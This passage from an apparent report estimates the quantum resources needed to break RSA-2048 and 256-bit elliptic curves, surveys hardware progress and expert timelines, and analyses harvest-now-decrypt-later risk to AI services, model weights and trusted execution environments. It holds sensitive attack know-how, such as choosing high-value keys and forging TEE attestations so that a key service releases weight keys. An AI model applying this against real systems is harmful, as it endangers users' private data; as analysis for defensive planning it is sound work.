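| 2012 estimates | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | 220 million to a billion | About a day for the lower figure | Surface code |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% errors, 1-microsecond cycle, neighbours only |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | 897,864 | 4.96 days | Same as 2019 |
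| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Same as 2019 |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Neutral atoms | 11,961 | 264 days | 0.07% errors, 1-millisecond cycle |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Neutral atoms | About 26,000 | 10 days | 130 Toffoli gates at once, preliminary |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | Neutral atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days | 1,160 Toffoli gates at once, preliminary |
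| Häner and colleagues, September 2026 | 256-bit curve | Trapped ions | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt | 29.5-millisecond cycle, 63% estimated success |
| Iceberg, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | Several | 72,000 | 3.7 days | Connections that can change during the run |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days | About one bit flip per qubit per century |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit curve | Cat qubits | 29,588 | 62 minutes | Negligible bit flips, rough upper bound |

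The circuits for elliptic curves are still improving quickly. In March 2026, the circuits from Babbush and colleagues needed 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates. By September, Häner and colleagues had reduced this to about 40 million, starting from circuits that Schrottenloher had published. Żarski and colleagues describe an open contest to improve the circuit for adding two points on the curve. By late July, the best entry's qubit count multiplied by its gate count was more than 50% lower than the reference circuit's, although the two circuits were scored under different counting rules.

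### Trading qubits for time

A machine with fewer qubits isn't necessarily easier to build or more useful to an attacker. Gates on neutral atoms and ions are hundreds or thousands of times slower than on superconducting chips. But atom and ion qubits can move, which suits the dense codes, and this is why the slow machines in the table have so few qubits.

Babbush and colleagues calculate their run time from the control system's reaction time. A Toffoli gate takes 10 microseconds plus an allowance of 50%, so 70 million of them take about 18 minutes. In the 11,961-atom design, a Toffoli gate takes about 250 cycles of a millisecond each, or a quarter of a second, and 90 million of them take 264 days. The smallest version, with 9,739 atoms, has a less capable processing block and would need about two and a half years for the curve by Cain and colleagues' timing formula. A slightly larger version,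 with 11,033 atoms, would need more than a century for RSA-2048. The "10,000 qubits" in the title of their paper is therefore a poor guide to the size of computer that a practical attack needs.

Adding qubits shortens the run because the machine can perform more gates at once. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that 610,530 cat qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in 1.25 hours instead of three days. They also estimate that using 1,405 fewer qubits than the balanced design would lengthen the run to eight days.

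A slow machine would need far more qubits to match a fast one. With one-microsecond cycles, the design by Webster and colleagues would break RSA-2048 in eight hours using a million physical qubits. With one-millisecond cycles, a million ions would take almost three months, and finishing in a week would take 12 million. The ion estimates assume that ions make only a tenth as many errors as the faster machine's qubits.

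Babbush and colleagues find that a machine with slower cycles also needs more qubits to produce magic states at the same rate. To finish the second half of their attack in nine minutes, the machine would need half a million magic states a second. They estimate that producing these would take 25,000 physical qubits if each cycle lasts one microsecond, and 2.5 million if each lasts 100 microseconds.

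Multiplying the number of qubits by the run time gives a rough measure of the total work. The attack on the curve takes at most about 8,000 qubit-days on the superconducting machine and about 500,000 on IonQ's, even though IonQ's machine has about 1/25 as many qubits.

### Assumptions that hardware has not yet met

The estimates also differ in how far they go beyond existing hardware. Gidney's estimate and the one by Babbush and colleagues both assume error rates and connections between qubits like those of Google's current processors, which have around a hundred qubits. Nobody has shown that a machine with thousands of times as many qubits would work equally well.

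The design by Pappalardo and colleagues needs qubits that suffer bit flips much less often. Each run uses 22,593 qubits for 7.84 hours, or about 20 years of qubit operation in total. If each qubit suffered a bit flip once a century, they estimate that failed runs would delay the attack by 11%. They acknowledge that even two months between bit flips is far longer than anything yet measured. If each qubit suffered a bit flip about once an hour, the machine would need another layer of error correction and about 45,000 qubits.

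The faster versions of the neutral-atom design depend on operating on many logical qubits in one block at once. Simulations have tested about ten such operations at once, while the ten-day attack on the curve would run 130 Toffoli gates in parallel. Cain and colleagues call these estimates preliminary. They also assume a cycle of one millisecond. A recent experiment took several milliseconds per cycle, though its team had not optimized it for speed.

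The main uncertainty in Iceberg's design is the decoder. Webster and colleagues allow the decoder 10 microseconds when a cycle takes one microsecond, as Gidney does for the surface code, but errors in a quantum LDPC code are much harder to work out. Their simulations used a method that finds the most likely errors but is too slow for a running machine. *Pinnacle Architecture* reports that IBM has a decoder that takes less than half a microsecond, but for a code with a distance of 12, while Iceberg's original design for RSA-2048 uses a distance of 24.

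Gidney raised the decoder problem, but he accepts that, in general, connections between distant qubits can greatly reduce the number of qubits needed. Babbush and colleagues think half a million qubits with simple connections are likely to be more feasible than a smaller machine with complex ones. Gidney and most of that team work for Google, which builds chips with simple connections, and the smallest estimates come from companies promoting other designs. The Google estimates depend on the fewest new hardware abilities, so they are the safer guide to what a large superconducting machine could do. The other estimates show that a much smaller machine might be enough if one of these hardware problems can be solved.

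A processor's qubit count can be misleading. A 2021 design by Gouzien and Sangouard would break RSA-2048 in 177 days with only 13,436 qubits in its processor. It also needs a separate quantum memory with 28 million storage positions, and no such memory exists.

### How many keys one machine could break

Each key generally requires a separate attack. In a year of uninterrupted running, the machine Babbush and colleagues describe could make up to 29,000 attacks on elliptic-curve keys, and the one Gidney describes could break about 74 RSA-2048 keys.

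IonQ's machine could make 14 attempts a year. In *We Just Published the First Full-Stack Blueprint* (2026), IonQ proves that each attempt has at least a 40.7% chance of success and estimates the chance at 63.3% under common mathematical assumptions. At those rates, the machine would break about six to nine keys a year. IonQ says more qubits could shorten each attempt substantially.

An attacker with many target keys can share some of the work between them. Babbush and colleagues cite a method by Litinski that needs about 50 million Toffoli gates per key in a batch, compared with about 200 million for a single key. Each additional key still takes a large computation.

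An attacker who could break only a few keys a year would choose the ones that give access to the most. A connection between a user's phone and an AI service normally has its own key exchange, so breaking one exposes only the prompts and answers sent over that connection. A signing key can be much more useful to an attacker. Someone who recovers a certificate authority's private key can forge certificates for any number of servers until browsers and phones stop trusting the authority. Such a key may stay in use for years, so taking 26 days, or even 264, to break it could be fast enough.

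Speed matters most when the attacker has to finish before the key stops being useful. Babbush and colleagues give the example of a Bitcoin payment, which reveals a public key an average of about ten minutes before the network records the payment. If their machine had completed the first half of the computation beforehand, an attacker could use it to recover the private key in about nine minutes and redirect the payment. Eleven such machines sharing the work would take under a minute and a half. The atom and ion designs in the table are far too slow for this. Even nine minutes is too long to interfere with a user's question to a chatbot in transit, but an attacker who has recorded the connection can break its key exchange later.

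## How near such a machine is

No quantum computer in December 2026 comes close to breaking a real key. An attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve needs about 1,200 logical qubits and 40 to 90 million Toffoli gates. The leading superconducting and ion processors have about a hundred physical qubits, and their largest encoded computations have run thousands of operations. Several competing kinds of hardware are in development, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Building a Quantum Computer, One Fragile Qubit at a Time* (2026), nobody yet knows which will succeed.

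### Superconducting chips

Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits. Google reports an error rate of 0.12% for its two-qubit gates, in a statement carried by TipRanks' *Google Quantum has achieved demonstration of verifiable quantum advantage*. That is close to the 0.1% that Gidney and Babbush's team assume. In 2024 Google used the chip to store one logical qubit in surface-code patches of distance 3, 5 and 7. Each increase in distance cut the logical qubit's error rate by a factor of about 2.1. Google's Newman told Physics World, "We still have a long way to go."

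At distance 7, the logical qubit failed about once in 700 cycles, but the attack on a curve can tolerate only about one failure in 100 trillion. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, each step up in distance should reduce errors tenfold when physical errors are 0.1%, so a distance of 25 would be enough. At the rate of reduction Google measured in 2024, the distance would have to be about 75, which requires 11,250 physical qubits per logical qubit instead of 1,250. Google has since improved the chip's gates, so a new test should do better.

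Google also ran a distance-5 patch for a million cycles while decoding the errors as they occurred. The run lasted about one second and only stored information, without computing on it, whereas the fastest attack on an elliptic curve takes 18 minutes. The decoder took 63 microseconds on average to respond, but the published attacks require the control system to respond within 10.

Computing with logical qubits is harder than storing them. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports three kinds of logical gate on a 107-qubit chip, without discarding any failed runs. *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar method of joining and splitting patches of qubits. The patches on the 107-qubit chip had a distance of only 3, enough to correct a single error, and the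 three gates don't include the Toffoli gate.

IBM's newest chip, Nighthawk r2, has 120 qubits and can run more than 7,500 operations (Dotson, 2026, *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations*). Error rates vary widely across the chip. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports results for a distance-3 patch at 88 positions. After five rounds of checks, the chance of a logical error ranged from 3.4% to 17.2% in one type of test and from 6.0% to 39.8% in the other. An attack would need all of its logical qubits to work, so the worst parts of a chip matter more than the average.

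In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a computation on logical qubits that was beyond the leading methods for simulating it on ordinary computers. It used 70 logical qubits and thousands of logical operations, and its effective error rate was lower than that of the physical qubits, according to The Quantum Insider's *IBM and University of Chicago Demonstrate Verified Logical Quantum Computation* (2026). Even the shortest attack on elliptic-curve cryptography needs thousands of times as many operations.

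IBM plans to use quantum LDPC codes, the dense codes described earlier, for larger machines. The bigger of its two main codes stores 12 logical qubits in 288 data qubits. IBM's estimates assumed that the circuit that runs this code has a distance of 18, but *Certifying quantum code and circuit distances at scale* (2026) proved that a reconstruction of that circuit has a distance of 16. Eight badly placed faults, rather than nine, can therefore cause a logical error. The setback is modest, and the smaller code had the distance IBM assumed.

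### Trapped ions

Quantinuum's Helios has only 98 qubits, but they are the most accurate of any large machine. Sandia National Laboratories' *In the Mountain West, a quantum computing collaboration announces major results* gives a fidelity of 99.921% for two-qubit gates, or an error rate of 0.079%. Each qubit is an ion that can interact with any other.

The Quantum Insider's *Illuminating Helios* (2025) reports that the Helios machine produced 94 logical qubits in one experiment and 48 in another. The 94 used only four extra ions, so the code can detect an error but not locate it, and the operator has to discard the run. This is workable for short programs, but if each step had a 1% chance of a detected error, only about one run in 23,000 would get through 1,000 steps. The 48 used two ions each and could correct errors, so they are the better measure of progress.

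In November 2026, Helios set a record of five failures per million logical operations, ten times better than its previous best (Rojas, 2026, *A Colorado machine logged five mistakes across one million operations this fall*). At that rate, even IonQ's attack on an elliptic curve would have about 200 errors per run, and Toffoli gates are harder than most operations. A code designed for Quantinuum's hardware, which encodes two logical qubits in 20 physical ones, might reduce the rate to between one in a million and one in 100 million. That estimate comes from simulations that assume better gates on future machines (Quantum Computing Report, 2026).

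### Neutral atoms and cat qubits

In 2025 a group at Caltech held 6,100 caesium atoms in an array of laser traps, more than half the roughly 10,000 atoms used in the smallest attack designs by Cain and colleagues. That comparison overstates how close the array is to breaking a key. The group kept its atoms in superposition for about 13 seconds and performed accurate operations on single atoms, but it didn't carry out the two-qubit gates that an array needs to run an algorithm. A computer also has to measure some atoms partway through a calculation without disturbing their neighbours, and replace atoms that escape from their traps.

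Experiments that do compute use far fewer atoms. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Quantum Logical-Qubit Leaderboard* credits the American company QuEra with 96 logical qubits made from 448 atoms, in a code that can correct one error per block. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) describes 30 logical qubits made from 80 atoms, in a code that can detect errors but not correct them. Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026) reports repeated rounds of error correction, with lower logical error rates in larger codes. Two-qubit gates on atoms had reached an error rate of about 0.3% by 2025, roughly four times the rate Cain and colleagues assume.

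Cat qubits are at an earlier stage. In 2025, Amazon's Ocelot chip stored one logical qubit in five cat qubits, with an error rate of 1.65% per cycle. The same year, Alice & Bob reported a cat qubit that lasted about an hour between bit flips, but the company's smallest design needs qubits that last about a century between flips.

| Platform | Physical qubits | Two-qubit error rate | Logical qubits shown | Longest or best encoded run |
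|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | 105 (Willow), 120 (Nighthawk r2) | 0.12% (Willow) | 1 at distance 7 (Willow), 70 encoded (IBM and Chicago) | A million cycles of storage, or thousands of operations |
| Trapped ions | 98 (Helios) | 0.079% | 48 with correction, 94 with detection only | Five failures per million operations |
| Neutral atoms | 448 in a computation, 6,100 in an array | About 0.3% | 96 | Repeated rounds of correction |
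| Cat qubits | 5 storing data (Ocelot) | Not comparable | 1 | Storage, with 1.65% errors per cycle |
| Attack on a 256-bit curve | About 12,000 to 500,000 | About 0.1% or lower | About 1,200 | 40 to 90 million Toffoli gates |

### What the companies promise for 2029

IBM has published the most detailed schedule. It planned a first module combining memory and logic, Kookaburra, for 2026, and two linked modules for 2027 (IBM, 2025). In 2029 it intends to finish Starling, which would run 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits, according to The Quantum Insider's *Engineering Fault Tolerance* (2025). That is about enough gates for the shortest attacks on an elliptic curve, although those attacks are counted in Toffoli gates, each of which may take several of IBM's gates. Starling would also have only a sixth of the logical qubits those attacks need. In 2024 Quantinuum also set 2029 as the date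 for its fault-tolerant machine, Apollo.

Google's *Our quantum hardware* lists six milestones on the way to a large error-corrected computer. The company reached the first in 2019 and the second in 2023. It had not yet reached the third, a long-lived logical qubit, when it described its plans after Willow.

IBM has a fairly good record of meeting its dates, though often with a different machine from the one it first planned. In 2020 it promised a chip with more than 1,000 qubits for 2023, and it delivered one in December 2023. It then turned to smaller, more accurate chips. It also aimed to show a quantum advantage over ordinary computers by the end of 2026. According to *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry* (Vellante, 2026), it is generally accepted that IBM has met that goal.

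This November IBM changed its plans again. Holwerda (2026), in *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027*, quotes an Ars Technica report that the company now intends to link two Nighthawk chips instead of nine next year. Each will have 520 qubits, so the total hardly changes. Linking chips is still difficult. Dotson reports that IBM's connections between two older Nighthawks reached a fidelity of 99.4%, against a target of 99.9%. IBM's past successes are weak evidence about Starling, because none of them required a long error-corrected computation.

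### What experts expect

The longest-running survey comes from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation, and the security company evolutionQ. Its seventh edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, dated 9 March 2026, puts the chance of a quantum computer that can break current public-key cryptography at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within 15. The 2024 edition put the ten-year chance at 19% to 34%.

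Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely someone was to build a machine that could factor an RSA-2048 number in under 24 hours. Each expert chose a range of probabilities, such as 30% to 70%. The averages of 28% and 49% come from a pessimistic and an optimistic reading of those ranges. The experts disagreed widely. According to Ivezic's commentary on the survey, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), six experts thought the chance within ten years was above 70%, but seven put it at 5% or less.

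The panel included Peter Shor. Twelve members were in Europe, nine in North America, three in Asia and two in Oceania, with none in China. The panel had shrunk from 37 people in 2023, and Ivezic argues that two or three people choosing a different range could change the average strikingly. That objection is only partly convincing. If the optimistic average uses the top of each range, each expert who moves up into the middle range from the one below adds about 1.5 points, so three such moves would explain less than a third of the 15-point rise since 2024. A change in who answered could explain more of the rise, and the surveys from 2019 to 2021 gave higher estimates for the mid-2030s than this one.

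Ivezic makes a stronger point about timing, which is that the experts answered before the 2026 estimates by Babbush, Cain and Webster and their colleagues appeared, all of which reduced the size of machine an attack needs. The question also covered only breaking RSA-2048 within a day. Shaw, in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, argues that elliptic curves will be broken much earlier and that RSA-2048 is the wrong benchmark. For both reasons, the same panel would probably now give a figure higher than 28% to 49% for elliptic curves. Mosca and Ivezic both have a commercial interest in the subject because they run firms that advise on quantum security, but the panel's answers span almost the whole scale.

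Forrester's *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely* projects that quantum computers will be able to break RSA-2048 by 2030. It cites better logical qubits and rapid progress in attack methods. Both are real, but the date is hard to reconcile with hardware companies' schedules. IBM plans to finish Starling, a machine with 200 logical qubits, in 2029, and breaking RSA-2048 takes about 1,400. For Forrester to be right, IBM would have to improve much faster than planned, or someone else would have to succeed unexpectedly.

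Some researchers doubt that such a machine will ever work. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov argued in 2018 that a computer with 1,000 qubits would have about 10^300 continuously varying amplitudes, far too many for anyone to control. Error correction turns small drifts into definite bit flips and phase flips, so engineers don't need to control each amplitude. The mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that noise in quantum computers will prevent good error correction. Errors on Willow fell as the patch grew, which is evidence against this, but the results don't show whether errors will keep falling with thousands of times as many qubits.

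Others expect success but think it will take longer. Bill Coish, a physicist at McGill University who took part in the survey, listed an obstacle for each platform, such as the quality of connections between superconducting chips and the slow speed of neutral atoms. He said these were mainly engineering problems and expected someone to break RSA within 15 to 20 years. Given current hardware, his view is easier to defend than either a firm date of 2030 or a claim that the machine is impossible. However, anyone deciding how to protect data for a decade has to plan for the earlier outcomes too.

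### Whether AI shortens the wait

Researchers already use AI to decode errors. The team that ran logical gates on the 107-qubit chip used a neural network as its decoder. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit, tested on data from an older Google chip, made about 30% fewer errors than a fast conventional decoder and 6% fewer than a very accurate but slow one. The 30% reduction is about half the improvement that Willow got from one step up in code distance. AlphaQubit was too slow at the time to keep up with a running superconducting chip.

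AI has also helped with circuits and hardware. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor-Quantum reduces the number of resource-intensive gates in a circuit. For one type of multiplication, it found a method as efficient as the best known technique, but that type is used in a different family of elliptic curves from those that protect most web connections. In 2025, a team at the University of Science and Technology of China used a neural network to steer the lasers that arrange atoms, and placed about 2,000 atoms in 60 milliseconds.

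These contributions help with particular steps, but none removes the need to build and test thousands of accurate qubits. The evidence for a broader effect is weaker. Forrester expects practical quantum computing by 2030 partly because a consumer-goods company used "quantum AI" software to cut an optimization task from hours to minutes. That system combined quantum and ordinary solvers, and its success has little bearing on whether anyone can run Shor's algorithm. AI could shorten the wait most abruptly by finding a better algorithm or error-correcting code. A better algorithm can help without new hardware, as this year's rough halving of the Toffoli count for elliptic curves did.

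### Signs that the date is close

The size of the largest number factored is a poor warning signal. Even factoring 21 is impractical until error correction works well, and by then much larger numbers may follow quickly. Gidney recommends watching for better error correction and for solutions to the main problems in scaling up, such as replacing lost atoms during a computation.

One warning sign would be a logical qubit that fails less than once in a million cycles, a rate over a thousand times better than Willow's in 2024. Another would be Toffoli gates between logical qubits that fail less than about once in 100 million uses, since an attack on an elliptic curve needs at least 40 million of them. The designs with the fewest qubits also need a decoder that can keep up with a large quantum LDPC code. IBM planned to build a prototype real-time decoder in 2026, along with Kookaburra. A working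 Starling in 2029 would be the clearest warning, because breaking a curve would then mostly require adding logical qubits.

Public results may lag behind the state of the art. Ivezic reports that most of the 22 survey respondents who considered secret research by governments or companies thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more.

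## Recorded data that can be decrypted later

An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, once a large enough quantum computer exists. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) lists several ways to collect the traffic: intercepting it on the network, manipulating internet routing to send it through the attacker's equipment, or getting direct access to communications infrastructure. None of these requires breaking the encryption. The danger is greatest for data that will still be sensitive when it can be decrypted, such as a patient's questions to a medical model.

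### From a recording to readable text

Suppose the attacker records the traffic between the user's phone and the AI server. The recording contains the opening messages (the handshake), including the two public values from the key exchange, and the AES-encrypted question and answer. Years later, the attacker runs Shor's algorithm on one of the public values. In the earlier example, this recovers the phone's secret exponent, 7, from its public value, 17, which is enough to calculate the shared secret.

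An ordinary computer can then derive the same AES keys that the phone and the server used, by putting the shared secret and a hash of the recorded handshake through the same function. With those keys, it can decrypt the session.

Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, tested this sequence on TLS 1.3. No quantum computer can do the first step yet, so they modified the encryption software to log one side's secret exponent and treated the logged value as the quantum computer's output. Their program rebuilt all of the session's secrets from that value and the recorded traffic, and a standard network tool decrypted the contents. The method also worked on SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers, and on QUIC, which carries almost half of mobile traffic. The experiment shows that the attacker needs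 no secret other than the exponent, but not that a quantum computer could feasibly recover it.

The attacker has to keep an exact copy of the TLS handshake, because changing one byte would change the keys, but the handshake is only about 2,160 bytes. Encrypted data can't be compressed, but magnetic tape is cheap and lasts more than 50 years. Blanco-Romero and colleagues give a price of $5.25 per terabyte. If a short conversation takes 20 kilobytes, including the handshake, one terabyte holds 50 million conversations.

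### Why deleting the keys does not help

In TLS 1.3, the phone and the server choose new secret exponents for every full handshake and can delete them, along with the AES keys, when the session ends. This gives the connection forward secrecy, which means someone who later steals the server's long-term private key still can't decrypt old recordings. Some older TLS 1.2 connections lack this protection because they send the session's secret encrypted with the server's RSA key. Anyone who breaks that one key can decrypt every such session recorded while the key was in use.

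Forward secrecy doesn't stop a quantum attack. Even after the phone erases its exponent, 7, the attacker can calculate it from the recorded public value, 17. OpenAI's commitment to keep no prompts from eligible business customers doesn't affect copies recorded on the way to OpenAI. Running the model in a TEE doesn't help either, because the recording was made outside it.

Forward secrecy forces the attacker to run a separate quantum computation for each key exchange. The machine that Babbush and colleagues describe could break up to 29,000 elliptic-curve keys a year, so it would need about 1,700 years to break the keys for the 50 million conversations on that one terabyte of tape. Quantum computing time is a much tighter limit than storage, and an attacker would have to choose which conversations to decrypt.

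The network addresses at both ends of a connection help with that choice, since they might show that a hospital or a ministry was connecting to an AI company. Most TLS connections also send the server's name unencrypted at the start. A newer feature, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name, but this helps little unless many sites share a network address.

Breaking one key exchange can also expose much more than one conversation. TLS 1.3 can change its AES keys during a long connection, but it computes each new key from the previous one, so an attacker who recovers the original shared secret can calculate them all. A returning phone can skip the key exchange and reuse a secret from an earlier session, so breaking the earlier session exposes the new data too. A connection between two companies' servers might carry many users' prompts under a single key exchange.

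SSH can instead run a new key exchange partway through a connection. When Blanco-Romero and colleagues had it do this at the highest frequency they tested, a five-megabyte transfer used 37 separate exchanges and took only 2.1% more storage. They consider this one of the best defences short of post-quantum cryptography. How much it helps depends on the speed of the attacker's quantum computer. At 18 minutes per key, breaking all 37 keys would take about 11 hours, which an attacker might well accept for an important file. On IonQ's proposed machine, it would take more than two and a half years.

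### Why forgery has to wait

Digital signatures have a different deadline from encryption. If the phone checked the server's signature in 2026, when nobody could forge it, a forgery made in 2036 can't change which server the phone was talking to. An attacker can forge signatures only once they can recover the private key, and the forgeries work only on devices that still trust the matching public key.

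*Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?* (Caballar, 2026) quotes IBM's Ray Harishankar, who prefers the phrase "steal now, forge later". The phrase is a little misleading, because a forger mainly needs the public key, which is usually available to anyone. There is still reason to act early, because some public keys are hard to replace. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) singles out firmware, the first software a device runs, because devices stay in service for a long time and are difficult to update. Signed documents are another reason to act early, since a forger could backdate a contract.

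Once forgery is possible, it may be hard to notice, because a signature made with the recovered private key passes the same check as a genuine one and the attacker never has to break into the owner's systems. A forged attestation could cause a key service to give a fake TEE the key that decrypts a model's weights.

### Mosca's inequality

The usual test for whether data are at risk comes from the mathematician Michele Mosca, co-author of the expert survey in the previous section. Data are exposed if

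x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years until the migration to post-quantum cryptography is complete, and z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old methods.

The sum gives the date when the last vulnerable data stop being sensitive. Suppose an AI service needs four years to migrate, users' health conversations must stay secret for 20 years, and the machine arrives in year 10. A conversation recorded just before the migration finishes, in year 4, must stay secret until year 24, but the attacker can read it from year 10, so it is exposed for 14 years. A conversation recorded today must stay secret until year 20, so it is exposed for ten years.

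The following table applies the test to several kinds of AI data, assuming the machine arrives in ten years. The third column is for a four-year migration and the fourth is for a six-month one.

| Data | Years they must stay secret | Longest exposure, four-year migration | Longest exposure, six-month migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 20 | 14 years | 10.5 years |
| Frontier model weights | 2 | None | None |
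| Training data from financial audits | 7 | 1 year | None |
| Training data from patient records | 25 | 19 years | 15.5 years |

The secrecy periods for the training data are the low ends of ranges from Blanco-Romero and colleagues, who give 25 to 50 years for health records, more than seven years for financial audits and more than 25 years for classified communications. The 20 years for health conversations is an assumption, and fairly low by comparison. Text copied from public websites doesn't need to stay secret.

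How long prompts need to stay secret varies widely, even within one service. A request to fix a paragraph may never be sensitive, while a question about a genetic disease could stay sensitive for the rest of the user's life. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) lists medical histories, legal files and financial archives as the most exposed data, and people share all of these with chatbots. A provider usually can't tell in advance which conversations will be sensitive, so it has to protect every connection for the longest period that any conversation needs.

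The six-month column is realistic for at least two companies. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that they now planned to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. That would avoid any exposure of audit data. It would also protect new health conversations, but not any that an attacker has already recorded. A conversation from December 2023 that has to stay secret until 2043 would still be exposed for seven years.

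Even when the inequality holds, data sent today may never be decrypted, so Blanco-Romero and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that capturing data today "guarantees future compromise". An attacker must have recorded the session and must consider it worth a quantum computation, and early machines might break only a few keys a year. The migration time also does not affect data sent today, which are exposed only if x alone is greater than z.

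### When the wait might end

The ten-year figure is a guess, and the experts surveyed by Mosca and Piani disagreed widely about it. If the machine took 15 years to arrive, health conversations would still be exposed but the audit data would not. If it took five, frontier weights would be exposed too, unless the migration finished within three years.

Recorded data may also become readable without a quantum computer. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the encryption now used online. The companies said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but they didn't say which encryption methods were affected.

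Valsorda, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers and that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He argues that a new quantum algorithm would be a serious threat only alongside big progress in quantum hardware, which the NSA didn't mention. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite said on December 3 that the announcements would also fit a better quantum algorithm or better quantum error correction, and that no public information favoured any of the three explanations. The companies later referred to mathematical weaknesses, which makes error correction an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out a quantum algorithm.

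If Valsorda is right, attackers could decrypt some recordings much sooner than in ten years, and they might not be limited by quantum computing time. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was valid but didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He said it would remain "the domain of national security". That is only slightly reassuring about recorded traffic, because intelligence agencies are the most likely to have large collections of it.

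### Are model weights a prime target?

Model weights are among the most valuable files an AI company has, but recorded weights lose their value quickly. If weights are useful for two years and the migration takes four, even the last vulnerable weights would be obsolete in year 6, four years before the machine arrives. They would be exposed on that schedule only if they stayed valuable for more than six years. Someone who steals the weights through an administrator's account, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example, can use them straight away.

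The size of the weights is a weaker objection, because two terabytes of tape cost about $10.50. It is harder to record the right link when the company moves the file, which takes about 27 minutes at ten gigabits a second. The transfer may also stay inside a cloud provider's own network, which an outsider would find harder to tap than the public internet.

However, an attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights doesn't need to record that transfer. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the key service encrypts the key for the weights with a server's public key and sends it to that server. The attacker only needs to record this one message, which takes up a few kilobytes including the handshake around it. Breaking the server's public key then reveals the key for the weights, which decrypts any copy encrypted with it. If the message was sent over TLS, the attacker must also break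 the TLS key exchange, so decrypting the whole model takes two quantum computations. The attacker has many chances to record such a message, because every new server needs one.

The company can't undo this later. It can cancel a password that an attacker finds in an old recording, but re-encrypting its files with a new key has no effect on a copy the attacker already holds. Using AES-256 for the file doesn't help either, because the attacker gets the key from the delivery.

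Weights can also stay sensitive after they stop being commercially useful, because models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and can repeat them. If the company in the earlier example trained its medical model on patient records, the weights may need to stay secret for as long as the records do. By Mosca's inequality, that model would be more exposed than a far more valuable frontier model trained on public text. For most developers, though, users' conversations are a better reason to hurry than the weights are, because conversations are easier to record and stay sensitive for longer.

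### Is anyone collecting the data?

In 2023, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and NIST warned that attackers "could target" sensitive information now and decrypt it later, according to SoS-VO's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a summary on a security research site. The NSA said then that this could be particularly damaging for information that must stay secret for a long time. On December 2, 2026, the NSA went further, saying that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information", according to Schneier's *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

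The public evidence is much thinner than that wording suggests. The passage that Schneier quotes doesn't name a country, an incident or an amount of data. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the claim without supporting evidence. Caballar cites a Reuters investigation that describes "data harvesting on a grand scale" by governments, but her article appears on the website of IBM, which sells help with the migration.

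There is better evidence that governments intercept traffic in bulk. Blanco-Romero and colleagues describe state interception of encrypted traffic as well documented, and point to Russia's Yarovaya law, which shifts the cost of collection to internet providers. Their example of the US programme under Section 215 is less relevant, because it collected telephone records, not encrypted internet traffic. Evidence of interception also doesn't show that anyone keeps encrypted traffic for decades to decrypt it later.

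By one estimate, storing 1% of the world's internet traffic would cost about $1.1 billion for each year's worth of data, at cloud prices. Continuing the collection for ten years would cost tens of billions, since the archive keeps growing. These figures leave out the cost of intercepting the traffic, which could be substantial. A large state could afford this, but recording only the traffic of chosen organisations would be far cheaper. An AI company that handles millions of people's private questions would be a sensible target.

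The lack of public cases is weak evidence that nobody is recording encrypted data to decrypt later. Neither the phone nor the server can detect someone copying light from a fibre-optic cable, and victims wouldn't find out until the attacker used the decrypted data. The NSA may also have evidence that it can't publish without revealing its methods. An AI company that waits for a confirmed case before protecting its connections would be too late to protect data that had already been recorded.

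## What a quantum computer would break in a trusted execution environment

A large quantum computer would break the signatures that prove a trusted execution environment (TEE) is genuine and the public-key encryption that delivers a model's key to it. It would not break the encryption of the TEE's memory. An attacker could therefore get the key without attacking the protected chip, by making an ordinary computer look like a protected one and having the model's owner send the key to it.

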